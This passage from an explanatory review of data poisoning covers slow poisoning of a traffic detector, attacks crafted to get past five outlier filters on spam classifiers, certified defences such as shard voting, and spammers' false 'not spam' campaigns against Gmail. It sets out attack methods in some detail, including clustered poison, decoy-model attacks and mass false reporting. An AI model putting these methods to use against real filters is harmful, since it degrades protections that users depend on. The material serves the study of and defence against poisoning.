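Before retraining, the operator removes any period that the detector flagged, which may keep part of a large dose of chaff out of the training data. In slow poisoning, the attacker starts with a small dose and increases it every week. Each new model has trained on the chaff that the previous one accepted, so it accepts a little more.

When the traffic on the affected links grew by 5% a week, the chance of evading detection reached 50% after three weeks. An attacker with only one week would have needed to add about 18% at once for the same result. Three increases of 5% compound to about 16%, so the slow attacker ends up sending nearly as much chaff, but traffic changes little from week to week. With growth of 15% a week, the chance of evasion passed 70% within three weeks. The detector rejected a fairly large share of this chaff at first, but after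 about a month it rejected only around 5%, the same as on the slower schedules.

These results come from simulated traffic. Nelson had 24 weeks of real data, but the traffic changed so much from week to week that PCA often performed badly even without chaff. The simulated traffic kept the same daily and weekly pattern, which is ideal for PCA. The simulation shows that slow poisoning can defeat the detector under conditions that suit it, but the three-week figure may not apply to a real network.

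### ANTIDOTE

Chaff is effective against PCA because variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so a few extreme values can dominate it. For example, the seven values 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 and 11 have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.8. Changing the last value to 40 raises it to 10.6.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures spread in a way that resists such changes:

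MAD = median of |*x* − median of all values|

The median of the seven values is 10, and their distances from it are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The median of these distances is 1, so the MAD is 1. If the last value is 40, its distance is 30 instead of 1, but the MAD is still 1. It remains 1 even if the last three values are 40. An attacker has to control about half of the values to change the MAD without limit, and no measure of spread can do better. Statistics that tolerate some arbitrarily bad data are called robust.

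*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a detector built on this idea. The detector, also called ANTIDOTE, has the same overall design as the PCA detector but differs in three ways.

- **Centre.** It replaces the average with the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the measurements.
- **Components.** It chooses the directions with the largest MAD instead of the largest variance. There is no efficient way to find these exactly, so ANTIDOTE uses an approximate search called PCA-Grid, which other researchers had published in 2007. The search starts with one direction, tries a range of angles between it and each of the 54 axes, and keeps the direction with the largest MAD. It then repeats this with a narrower range of angles.
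- **Threshold.** The original threshold assumed that residuals follow a normal distribution, but the real ones included more large values than that. With the new components, the old formula would have set the threshold far too low and flagged too much legitimate traffic. ANTIDOTE assumes a Laplace distribution, in which large values are more common, and sets

threshold = median + *b* × ln(1 ÷ 2β)

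The median is taken over the squared residuals in training, *b* is proportional to their MAD, and β is the share of normal traffic the operator is willing to flag. For β = 0.1%, the threshold is 6.2 × *b* above the median. Because the threshold depends on the median and MAD, chaff that produces a few huge residuals barely moves it.

At every dose of the chaff that follows local traffic, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many attacks as PCA. At a dose of 10%, it missed roughly 14% of attacks instead of 28%. Nelson also compared the detectors across all possible thresholds, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. ANTIDOTE scored slightly lower than PCA on clean traffic but was already ahead with 5% chaff. As the dose increased, its score stayed fairly stable while PCA's fell towards 0.5.

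ANTIDOTE also did better than PCA against slow poisoning. When chaff grew by 1% or 2% a week, attackers had less than a 20% chance of evading ANTIDOTE after ten weeks. With 2% growth, their chance of evading PCA had passed 50% by then. Faster growth worked against ANTIDOTE for a few weeks, then became less effective because ANTIDOTE rejected more and more of the chaff.

ANTIDOTE loses little accuracy on clean traffic, but it still misses 14% of attacks, nearly four times the original rate. There may also be better attacks. The chaff from the attacker who knew everything was the most effective against PCA but the least effective against ANTIDOTE, because the researchers had optimised it for PCA. Adding a fixed amount at random had only a small effect on PCA, but it lost none of that effect against ANTIDOTE. This method changes about half of the periods, which is the point where the MAD stops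 being reliable. Nelson left open what the worst possible attack on ANTIDOTE would be.

Robust statistics may also be slow to accept legitimate changes. If a university starts sending large nightly backups across the network, the backups affect only a minority of the week's measurements, and a method that ignores such a minority may keep flagging them. The slow-poisoning tests could not measure this drawback because the pattern of their simulated traffic never changed.

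### What a limit on the attacker's share guarantees

Tests like these cover only the attacks that somebody thought of. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) proves a limit on what any attacker who controls a given share of the traffic can achieve. It studies a much simpler detector to make the proof possible.

A centroid detector computes the average of its last *n* training items, called the centre, and flags anything more than a fixed distance *r* from it. "Online" means that it learns continuously. In the version that the proof covers, each new item *x* moves the centre *c* a little:

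new *c* = *c* + (*x* − *c*) ÷ *n*

The attacker wants to drag the centre towards a planned attack until that attack lies within the radius. The best way is to keep sending items exactly on the edge, in the direction of the attack. The detector accepts each one, and the centre moves by *r*/*n*. If the attacker supplies all the traffic, *n* items move it by one radius and 5*n* items by five. A detector that never discards old data is much harder to move, because each new item counts for less. Moving it by *D* radii takes at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) items, which is about 147*n* for five radii. But such a detector also becomes very slow to adapt to legitimate changes.

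Now suppose that only a fraction ν of the items come from the attacker. When the centre has moved by *D* radii, an attacker's item pushes it another 1/*n* of a radius, and an honest item pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)·*D*, so the expected shift never exceeds

*D* = ν ÷ (1 − ν)

however long the attack continues. With 5% of the traffic, the attacker can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii on average. With 10% the limit is 0.11 radii, and with 50% it is a full radius.

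Kloft and Laskov applied this to 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of exploit. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. An attacker with 10% could get five of the 20 accepted, and the rest needed at least 13%. The predicted minimum for the most distant exploit was 15.2%, and in a simulation the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

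The proof assumes that the detector starts with clean data, that its radius never changes, that the average of honest traffic stays constant, and that all honest traffic lies within the original radius. The limit applies to the expected shift. The actual shift can be larger, but rarely is when *n* is large. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the detector.

The first version of the proof also assumes that the detector keeps learning from every honest item. In practice, when the centre moves, some honest items fall outside the radius and the detector rejects them, which leaves the attacker with a larger share of what it learns. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a second rule: if the false-positive rate rises above a limit α, the detector stops learning and returns to a safe earlier state. The maximum expected shift is then

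*D* = [ν + α(1 − ν)] ÷ [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With 10% of the traffic and a limit of 0.5%, this is 0.117 radii, only slightly more than before. To measure the false-positive rate reliably, the operator can hold back new traffic, perhaps for 24 hours, before the detector learns from it. The detector then adapts more slowly, and not at all while learning is off.

A source cap can help keep an attacker below the required share, and researchers have proved related guarantees for some classifiers. But a cap would not have protected the PCA detector. Kloft and Laskov count separate items, each of which comes from either the attacker or an honest user. A measurement of link traffic combines traffic from all senders, so an attacker who supplies a few percent of the volume can alter every measurement in the training data.

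### Detectors that learn from live streams

Many newer anomaly detectors use autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal data reconstructs normal inputs well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) tests slow poisoning on such detectors in industrial control systems, which run equipment like pumps and valves.

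The attacker controls one or more sensors and wants, for example, to report a low water level while a tank overflows. A sudden false reading would set off an alarm, so the attacker changes the readings gradually over several rounds of retraining. Each false reading must stay below the alarm threshold, and the retrained detector must not start raising alarms on normal data, since that would alert the operator. The plant's controller makes this harder because it reacts to the false readings. If a sensor reports too little water, the controller may open a valve, and the other sensors then show the effect.

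Kravchik and colleagues found attacks that worked on synthetic data, recordings from a real test facility and a simulated chemical plant. The simulation also showed how difficult it is to poison a system that responds. This difficulty gives some protection against slow poisoning, but it comes mostly from the physical process, so an autoencoder that monitors network traffic would not have it. They also assumed that the attacker fully knows the detector's design, which may be realistic for a state but not for most criminals.

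Other detectors update on labeled data after every item or small batch. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) poisoned five such classifiers as they learned from the traffic of internet-connected devices. They either replaced labels with wrong ones or added random noise of up to 10% of each feature's range. They defended the classifiers with adversarial training, here generating an extra poisoned copy of each batch and training on both.

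With wrong labels, the defence did more harm than the attack in several cases. The table shows each classifier's accuracy.

| Classifier | No attack, no defence | No attack, with defence | 40% wrong labels, no defence | 40% wrong labels, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 94% | 6% | 94% | 6% |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 94% | 94% | 94% | 6% |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 94% | 12% | 84% | 8% |
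| Streaming Random Patches | 94% | 11% | 29% | 15% |
| Leveraging Bagging | 90% | 43% | 19% | 30% |

The defence made four of the five classifiers much worse on clean data because half of their training data now had wrong labels. The paper highlights that Streaming Random Patches reached 91% with the defence when every label was wrong, but operators should not expect an attacker to falsify every label. If there are only two classes, changing a wrong label corrects it, so the extra copies probably gave the classifier back the correct labels.

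Even the 94% scores are doubtful, because the accompanying precision and recall are what a program would get by always choosing the most common class. The two tree classifiers that seemed to withstand 40% wrong labels may therefore have learned almost nothing to begin with.

Noise did less damage, and the defence sometimes helped. With noise in 40% of the training data, Leveraging Bagging's accuracy fell to 61% without the defence but was 90% with it. However, the defence reduced the Hoeffding Tree's accuracy on clean data from 94% to 69%.

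Nwokoye and colleagues also ran drift detectors, which monitor a classifier's errors for signs that the data have changed. The most sensitive one raised 15 alarms for Leveraging Bagging when 40% of the labels were wrong and none when the data were clean. For the Hoeffding Tree, it raised 13 alarms in both cases, so an operator could not have used those alarms to tell poisoning from ordinary change.

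## Five outlier filters tested against an attacker who knows them

RONI and ANTIDOTE did well mainly against attacks designed for undefended filters. An attacker who knows the defence can plan around it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, first published in 2018, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang took five common ways of removing outliers from training data and designed attacks to get past all of them. With 3% poisoned data, their strongest attack raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24%.

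### The contest

The attacker has the clean training data and the test data, and knows how the defender removes outliers and trains the model. The attacker may add poisoned examples, up to 3% as many as the clean ones, and chooses their content and labels. The defender receives the mixture without knowing which examples are poisoned or what the test data contain. The attacker tries to maximize the model's error on the test data, and the defender tries to keep it low.

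The defender follows the same recipe with each outlier filter:

1. Fit an anomaly score to all the training data, including the poison.
2. Score every example.
3. Drop the 5% of examples in each class that have the highest scores.
4. Train the classifier on the rest.

The classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM). It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and decides by whether the total is positive or negative. The main tests used 4,137 emails from a smaller Enron collection, about 30% of them spam, and 25,000 IMDB film reviews, which the classifier labeled as positive or negative. The features were counts of 5,116 different words in the emails and 89,527 in the reviews. Without poison, the error was 2.9% on the emails and 11.9% on the reviews.

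### Five ways to score an outlier

In the formulas below, *x* is an email's list of word counts, and *y* is its label, +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The class centre μ(*y*) is the average of all training emails with that label.

- **Distance to the class centre:** ‖*x* − μ(*y*)‖. This treats all words alike.
- **Slab:** |[μ(spam) − μ(legitimate)] · [*x* − μ(*y*)]|. This measures distance from the centre only along the line that joins the two centres.
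- **Training loss:** max(0, 1 − *y*·(*w*·*x*)), where *w* holds the weights of an SVM trained on all the data before any deletions. This penalty, called the hinge loss, is high for emails that the SVM gets badly wrong.
- **Singular-value decomposition (SVD):** ‖*x* − *V*·*V*ᵀ*x*‖, where the columns of *V* are the main directions in the data. Like the residual in the PCA traffic detector, this is the part of the email that those directions cannot reproduce.
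- **Nearest neighbours:** the distance from *x* to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the training data.

A small example shows how the slab score differs from plain distance. Suppose the word "prize" occurs four times in the average spam email and never in legitimate mail, while "report" occurs once in both. Two emails are labeled spam. The first contains "prize" four times and "report" five times, and the second contains "report" once and "prize" not at all. Both are 4 units from the spam centre. The first has a slab score of 0, because it differs from the centre only in its count of "report", which doesn't help separate spam from legitimate mail. The second scores 16, because it has the word counts of legitimate mail but a spam label.

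### Poison in clusters

A single strange email is far from its neighbours. But if the attacker sends six identical copies, each has five neighbours at distance zero and so gets the lowest possible score. The nearest-neighbour filter then keeps all six, however strange they are.

Clustering also helps the attacker against two of the other filters. A large enough cluster can create one of the main directions in the data, so the SVD filter can reproduce the clustered emails. An SVM reduces its total loss more by fitting a whole cluster than by fitting one odd email, so the clustered emails are more likely to have a low training loss.

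Koh and colleagues proved that varied poison generally does no more damage to a two-class SVM than clustered poison. Training ends when the pulls of all the examples on the weights balance. An email that the SVM gets wrong, or only narrowly right, pulls in proportion to its word counts, and only the sum of these pulls matters. The attacker can therefore replace all the poisoned spam with copies of a single email that is their average, and do the same for the poisoned legitimate mail. The average also passes the filter if the filter accepts everything between any two emails it accepts. In the Enron test, where 3% poison is 124 emails, copies of two different emails can do as much damage as 124 different ones. The proof assumes that the filter's limits stay fixed and allows fractions of a copy, so it holds only approximately in practice.

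A defender could delete duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random variation to each copy. Some variation arises anyway because word counts must be whole numbers. If the calculated count for a word is 0.3, the attacker includes the word in 30% of the copies. Rounding scatters the copies, so the researchers repeated each rounded email two or three times and allowed for rounding when they calculated the poison.

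### Poison just inside the limits

Clusters do not defeat the distance and slab filters, which depend on the class centres. A few poisoned emails cannot move an average of thousands very far, especially since the distance filter deletes the most extreme ones. But because the poison hardly changes the filters' limits, the attacker can calculate them from the clean data and look for the most damaging emails that fall within them.

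The search is difficult because the attacker must work out how each change to the poison would affect the trained classifier. One of the three attacks estimates this effect directly and adjusts the poison step by step. It took 286 minutes to raise the classifier's error to 17% on the Enron emails.

In the other two attacks, the attacker first makes a decoy, which is a bad classifier they want the defender to end up with. They train it on the clean data plus copies of test emails with the wrong labels. They then calculate poison that pulls the defender's training towards the decoy and has a low loss under it. If the attack works, the defender's classifier resembles the decoy, so the poison also has a low training loss under the defender's classifier and passes the loss filter. The faster of these attacks reached 17% error in 27 seconds.

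### How much damage the attacks did

The researchers tested each outlier filter separately. Against whichever one limited the damage most, the strongest attack raised the error to 23.7% on the Enron emails and 29.2% on the film reviews. A program that labeled every Enron email "legitimate" would be wrong about 30% of the time, so the poisoned classifier was only slightly better than having no spam filter.

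Older attacks did much less damage against the same filters. Adding real emails with flipped labels raised the error by only about two percentage points, even when the defender used just the distance filter. An earlier version of the step-by-step attack could not raise the error above 10%, and an earlier version of the strongest attack reached 10.0% against the training-loss filter. An error of 10% is still more than three times the error on clean data, but a defender who had tested only the older attacks would have greatly underestimated the risk.

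The distance filter was essential because without it a few extreme examples could change the classifier arbitrarily. The slab and training-loss filters each reduced the error on the Enron dataset by a few percentage points. The SVD and nearest-neighbour filters contributed almost nothing.

The step-by-step attack was less effective on images than on text. It hardly affected a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, and it raised the error on pictures of dogs and fish from 1% to 8%. Koh and colleagues suspect that text is easier to attack because it has far more features and its classes are less clearly separated.

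### Why stronger regularisation can hurt

Regularisation, the λ term in the training formula, keeps an SVM's weights small. This limits how much any one example can change them, so regularisation seems like an easy defence against poisoned training data.

In the Enron tests, more regularisation generally increased the error when the defender used the distance filter. The poison and the emails that the filter deleted were the same, so the difference came from training. A classifier with little regularisation can fit the poison and still get most genuine emails right, but strong regularisation limits how well it can do both, so it makes more mistakes on genuine mail.

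Weak regularisation is not a reliable defence either. When the defender used a tenth of the strength the attacker expected, the step-by-step attack caused less than 10% error, but the strongest attack still caused 22%. Stronger regularisation could also help the training-loss filter, because it changed the classifier enough to expose some of the poison.

### Does the attacker know too much?

Koh and colleagues argue that a defence should hold even against an attacker who has the defender's training mail and the test emails, though few attackers have even the training mail. They add that an attacker who wants particular items misclassified knows in advance what those items are. For example, someone who wants a fake-news detector to accept a certain website can collect its articles.

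That reply is convincing for targeted attacks, but the main experiments measured errors on ordinary mail. The decoy models were trained on wrongly labeled copies of the same test emails later used to measure the damage, so the error on new mail might be lower than 24%. The researchers did not test an attacker who had only similar mail, but they did test one who was wrong about the training method. When the defender used a different loss function or stopped training early, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the training-loss filter greatly reduced the damage.

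The attacker here also controls the labels, which many attackers can't do. The dictionary attacker could send any text, but the victim always labeled it "spam". The attacks tested here may need poison in both classes, and a person who read the emails might notice that they were nonsense or mislabeled. The 24% is best read as a warning about the worst case, not a prediction of what an outsider could do to a company's mail filter.

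### What the 5% cut costs

Even if the Enron data contain no poison, the recipe deletes 5% of each class, or about 207 genuine emails (62 spam and 145 legitimate). It also deletes 1,250 genuine film reviews if that dataset is clean. Koh and colleagues did not report how much this lowers accuracy. The average effect may be small, but as with any sanitisation, most of the loss is on unusual mail.

A successful attack makes this worse. With 124 poisoned emails, the training set has 4,261 emails, and the filter deletes 213 of them. If all the poisoned emails stay inside the filter's limits, all 213 deleted emails are genuine, and the poison's share of the remaining data rises slightly.

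*Sever* (2018) describes a better outlier filter, which looks for examples with an unusual effect on training instead of unusual content. With 1% outliers in Enron data, its error was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for simpler filters and 3% without outliers. Koh and colleagues called for someone to attack this method too. They doubted that more accurate models of normal data would solve the problem, because even with a perfect model, many examples that each look plausible can together shift an average.

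### An upper limit on the damage

Kloft and Laskov's proof covers only a simple anomaly detector. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated a limit on what any attack could do to a classifier protected by both the distance and slab filters. For any fixed set of weights *w*, the limit is

average loss of *w* on the clean data + ε × highest loss of *w* on any example the filter permits

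where ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The defender's training finds the weights with the lowest loss on the mixture, so its result cannot have a higher loss there than *w*. Each poisoned example adds at most the highest permitted loss to the loss of *w*. And because losses are never negative, the loss on the clean data alone cannot exceed the loss on the mixture.

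Suppose some *w* has an average loss of 0.04 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.1 on any permitted example. With 30% poison, the limit is 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.07. The hinge loss is at least 1 for every mistake, so the error cannot exceed 7%. The calculation searches for the *w* that gives the lowest limit. At each step it finds the permitted example with the highest loss and adjusts *w* to reduce that loss. These examples also form a strong attack, which shows how close the limit is to the damage an attacker can actually do.

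The result assumes that losses on test data are close to losses on training data, and that deleting genuine outliers hardly changes the classifier. With 30% poison, the certified limit on error was 7% for the handwritten 1s and 7s, and 10% for the dogs and fish. The worst attack the researchers found caused 4% error.

Those limits apply to a defender who knows the true class centres, but a real defender has to estimate them from poisoned data. With 30% poison, an attacker could move the estimated centres, which rotated the slab and let more harmful poison through. The error rose to 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish. With 5% poison or less, the image classifiers remained safe.

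Text was vulnerable even when the defender knew the true centres. On the film reviews, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. For the Enron emails, the gap between the limit and the best attack was wide, so the calculation could not show that the filter was safe. The calculation also needs clean data, which a defender with a live filter may not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage.

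### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a different kind of guarantee, which needs no clean data and works with any type of classifier. The method divides the training data into separate parts, or shards, and trains one model on each. The models then vote on every new item.

A hash function turns each example into a number, which determines the example's shard. The number must depend only on that example, so adding poison cannot move other examples between shards. Training must also be repeatable, with a fixed order and fixed random choices. One added example then changes only one shard, and therefore at most one vote.

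Suppose that 1,000 models vote 700 to 300 that an email is spam. Each poisoned example can at most turn one "spam" vote into a "legitimate" vote, which narrows the gap by two. After 199 such changes, the count is 501 to 499. The 200th produces a tie, which a fixed rule decides. In general,

poisoned examples tolerated = ⌊(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − *t*) ÷ 2⌋

where *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. The attacker may know everything, including the hash function. Removing an example counts the same as adding one, and altering an example counts as two changes.

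The formula guarantees that the verdict will stay the same, but not that it is correct. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the attacker's marker has no effect on a model trained without poison.

The drawback is that each of the 1,000 models trains on only a thousandth of the data. The table shows results for handwritten digits (60,000 training images) and for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. The last column gives the number of training examples an attacker could add or remove with at least half of the test images still classified correctly.

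| Data | Shards | Images per shard | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none |

Digits are so easy to recognise that 50 examples are nearly enough to train a model. On the photographs, 50 shards gave the best guarantee of the three settings, and it covered only nine changes in 50,000 images. Using more shards raises the maximum guarantee, which is half the number of shards, but makes the models so inaccurate that their votes split.

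The Enron emails would be hard to protect in this way. A guarantee against 124 poisoned emails requires at least 248 shards, which leaves about 17 emails in each, around five of them spam. Even then, the guarantee would hold only if all the models agreed. With 1,000 shards, each model would train on four emails.

Voting also makes a filter slow to learn about rare threats, because a rule that stops 200 poisoned examples from changing a verdict also stops 200 honest ones. If a new spam campaign appears in only 200 training emails, it can affect at most 200 of the 1,000 models, and the other 800 can outvote those 200.

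An operator could assign emails to shards by sender instead of by content. All the mail from one sender would then affect a single vote, so the guarantee would depend on the number of malicious senders instead of the number of malicious messages. The guarantee would still fail against an attacker with enough accounts.

There may be no defence substantially better than voting. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the best learning method needs *n* clean examples to judge an item correctly, a training set of *N* examples can withstand at most *N* ÷ *n* poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If the conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as each model learns as efficiently as possible from its shard.

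### Guarantees in 2025 and 2026

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calls the family of methods that includes shard voting the state of the art among defences with guarantees against general poisoning. The paper improves the guarantee against attackers who can change labels but cannot add examples. The usual formula assumes that one wrong label is enough to change a model's vote. The paper instead calculates how many wrong labels each model can withstand and combines the results.

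In one comparison on CIFAR-10, ten shards withstood 219 wrong labels for the median correctly classified image, while 1,000 shards withstood 173. On the digits, 12 shards withstood 356 and 1,200 withstood 82. A large number of shards is therefore not always necessary, but this depends on the model, and more shards did help when regularisation was weak. Levine and Feizi had already reached 392 wrong labels on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 shards and a different model, at 89% accuracy. Each of their models could learn from all the images, because only the labels were in doubt.

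The calculation by Mohgaonkar and colleagues is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, and they tested it only on images. It might suit a filter whose users can mislabel genuine mail, but it would not cover a spammer who sends new messages.

Other researchers have tried to certify a single model without dividing the data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) analyses the training process itself and presents this as a method defenders could combine with voting. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives exact answers for unmodified training. The main obstacle to exact answers is computation. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, an earlier mixed-integer programming method was practical only for a few hundred training examples.

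Some of the newer work suits security filters better. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) covers attackers who watch a model learn and adjust their poison as new data arrive. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends shard voting to linked data, which could include connections between computers or accounts. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) calculates how many verdicts in a group an attacker could change with a single set of poisoned data. Levine and Feizi assumed the attacker could use the full amount of poison against each item separately, which overstates the danger to a filter that judges thousands of items with the same models.

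There is still little evidence from security data. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) offers guarantees for malware classifiers against program files altered at the time of classification, but not against poisoned training data. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six defences on malware detectors, including a vote among five shards. A targeted poisoning attack still succeeded 82% of the time against the strongest defence. A vote among five models can guarantee a verdict against at most two poisoned examples.

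## How Gmail and Kaspersky guard what their mail filters learn

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far on their own copies of a filter, but real spammers have tried to poison Gmail's. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reported at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, blamed some of the most advanced spammer groups, which marked masses of spam as "not spam" so that the filter would learn to accept similar mail.

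This is an integrity attack in which the attackers choose the labels. Bursztein did not say how many false reports the groups made or whether more spam reached inboxes as a result, so the campaigns are good evidence that spammers try this attack, but not that it works.

### Why a filter needs its users' clicks

Google's engineers defined spam as anything the user doesn't want, which only the user can judge. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Gmail used those judgments in about 2007. For every source, such as an internet address or a domain, Gmail counted spam and legitimate messages, based on the filter's own classifications and on users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". It turned the counts into a reputation score and immediately labeled mail from sources with very low scores as spam. The clicks also supplied labels for training new rules, so a false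 click could both improve a spammer's reputation straight away and mislead the next version of the filter.

Honest reports are scarce because people report only the filter's mistakes, and many never report anything. Suppose a new kind of spam reaches 1,000 inboxes and 100 people report it. If the training program treats every unreported message as legitimate, it labels 900 copies as legitimate and 100 as spam. Taylor and colleagues used rules of thumb when selecting training examples to avoid such errors. They also noted that many users hardly ever look in the spam folder, so honest "not spam" reports are especially rare, and an attacker needs fewer false ones to outnumber them.

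Marketers noticed the value of these "not spam" clicks early. In 2010 the email consultant laura explained in *Beware the TINS Army* that some webmail providers used the clicks to decide which bulk senders to let back into the inbox. A client had suggested clicking "not spam" en masse to solve its delivery problems.

That June, Microsoft sued the spammer Boris Mizhen over a similar scheme at Hotmail, its webmail service. According to Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010), an associate of Mizhen's argued that the messages couldn't be spam, because many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox. Microsoft alleged that Mizhen had created those accounts to move the messages.

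Spammers can also use real people's accounts. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of reports at a large webmail provider and found bots voting "not spam" from compromised accounts. These votes let the spammers' IP addresses send mail for longer.

### Reports against innocent senders

False reports can also make a filter block legitimate mail. Bursztein described a black-market post about using Google's systems to take out a competitor and a 2017 campaign in which users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's mobile app.

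A small sender is easier to hurt in this way than a large one. Google sets a spam-rate limit of 0.3%, or three reports per thousand messages, and the email service Mailgun now alerts customers who reach it (Touil, 2026, *Mailgun Adds Alerts at Google's 0.3% Spam Rate Limit*). A shop that sends 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users would reach the limit with 15 reports. If five honest readers already report it, a rival could supply the other ten by signing up ten accounts for the shop's newsletter. A retailer that sends a million messages would need 3,000 reports to reach the limit. Google may discount suspicious reports, in which case the rival would need more accounts.

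Senders of 5,000 or more messages a day must meet further requirements, such as authenticating their mail and making it easy to unsubscribe. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* announced stricter enforcement from November 2025, including temporary and permanent rejections.

Gmail also relies on user reports in a scheme it started in September 2026, before the US midterm elections. Horne (2026) explains in *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails* that qualifying political committees can avoid the usual spam filtering if they pass identity and security checks and keep their spam rate below 0.3%. For a committee that mails 100,000 Gmail users, that means fewer than 300 reports. The committee's opponents could sign up for the mailing list and report every message.

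When the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission warned that Gmail's filtering might have partisan effects, Google replied that its filters use "objective signals", such as whether people mark an email as spam (Axios, *Scoop*, 2025). Spam reports don't depend on the political views of Google's staff, but an organised group of users can still manipulate them.

Bursztein recommends that reports never lead directly to a penalty. The operator should first check whether the reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence. He also warns against punishing whoever seems to benefit from fake activity, because attackers sometimes promote innocent people's content to get them penalised or to cover their own tracks.

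These checks take time, and some reports are urgent. Taylor and colleagues observed that the source and content of a phishing campaign can change every hour, so a filter has to learn quickly from few examples. An operator who waits for more evidence will let more of a real campaign through.

### How much one account may teach

Bursztein recommends protecting the training data by limiting how much of it can come from any one source, for example by capping the number of examples from each user. An operator can instead give less weight to each additional report from the same user.

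Suppose a filter receives 40,000 honest reports in a week. Half come from 10,000 ordinary users, who make two reports each, and half from 100 experts, such as company security staff, who make 200 each. An attacker adds 100,000 false reports. The table shows the attacker's share of the total under three rules. With decaying weights, an account's first report counts as 1, its second as 1/2, its third as 1/3, and so on.

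| Attacker's accounts | No limit | Cap of 10 reports per account | Decaying weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 accounts, 2,000 reports each | 71% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 10,000 accounts, 10 reports each | 71% | 83% | 65% |

Both rules work very well against 50 busy accounts. Against 10,000 accounts, the cap makes the problem worse because it removes none of the false reports but discards 19,000 honest ones, all from the experts. Decaying weights help a little, but the attacker still has most of the influence.

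Experts lose most of their influence under either rule. An expert makes 100 times as many reports as an ordinary user but has only about five times as much influence under the cap and four times as much with decaying weights. The operator could set a higher cap for people whose past reports were accurate, but their accounts would then be more valuable to steal.

An attacker can buy accounts and use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to send from many internet addresses. Ramachandran and colleagues therefore looked for groups of accounts instead of judging each one separately. Their clustering method found 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. It was nearly ten times as effective as older clustering methods, which looked for accounts that send spam. But at a service with 100 million honest accounts, that rate would wrongly flag 170,000 of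 them. This may be acceptable if the provider only ignores those users' reports, but not if it locks them out of their mail.

### Testing a new model before it takes over

Some poisoned data will get past any limit on sources, so Bursztein also recommends testing each new model before it replaces the old one. In a silent trial, which he calls a dark launch, both models classify the same traffic and the operator compares the results. The operator can instead give the new model a fraction of the traffic or run it on past mail.

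Differences between the two models are hard to interpret because retraining is meant to change some decisions. Suppose the models disagree on 20,000 of 10 million messages, and 500 of these are spam that the new model has wrongly learned to accept. If the staff check 200 disagreements at random, they will see about five of the 500. They might recognise a pattern, or they could mistake them for ordinary errors. An attacker who poisons slowly, as in the tests on network traffic, would also cause fewer new disagreements at each release. Comparing the new model with a much older version could reveal the accumulated change, but normal changes in mail would accumulate too.

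Bursztein's other test is a "golden dataset", a curated collection of attacks and normal content that a new model must classify correctly before release. It can catch a large error even if the silent trial looks normal, but only if the dataset includes the kind of mail affected. The dataset becomes outdated as mail changes, so the operator has to keep adding examples without including poisoned ones.

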